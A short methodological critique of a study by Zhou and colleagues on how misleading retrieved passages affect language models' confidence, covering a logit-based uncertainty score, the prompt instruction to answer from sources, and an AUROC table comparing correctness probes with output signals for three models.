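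The measure of uncertainty needs care, because Zhou and colleagues calculated it from logits instead of probabilities. For the K highest logits a₁ to a_K at one token, it is

u = K / Σₖ (aₖ + 1)

This equals 1 / (average logit + 1). Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the token probabilities unchanged, but if the average was 25, it lowers u from 0.038 to 0.028. So a lower u doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives its answer a higher probability. The researchers also averaged only the ten lowest values of u in each answer, so the score describes the answer's most certain tokens.

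According to the extended version (2025), the prompt with passages included an instruction to answer only from the supplied sources, and the prompt without passages did not. A model that follows this instruction can be certain about what is in the passage, and when it repeats the passage's false claim, it is doing what it was instructed to do. Testing the same passages without the instruction would show whether the model had become more certain of the false claim itself.

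Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether an answer was right. The table compares the best probe with the best of three signals from the model's output: average log-probability, P(True) and a score based on the logits.

| AUROC | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B, output signal | 0.597 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
| Fanar1-9B, probe | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.833 |
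| Qwen2.5-7B, output signal | 0.642 | 0.774 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probe | 0.794 | 0.812 | 0.703 |
| Gemma 3 12B, output signal | 0.790 | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Gemma 3 12B, probe | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.834 |

The probes outperformed the output signals in eight of the nine comparisons, though by only 0.01 to 0.04 on TriviaQA. The comparison also favored the probes, because the researchers tried more of them than output signals. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues tested the probes on answers given without misleading passages. A probe that works on those answers could still miss a confident answer copied from a false source. The obvious test set would be the questions on which a passage had changed a right answer to a wrong one.
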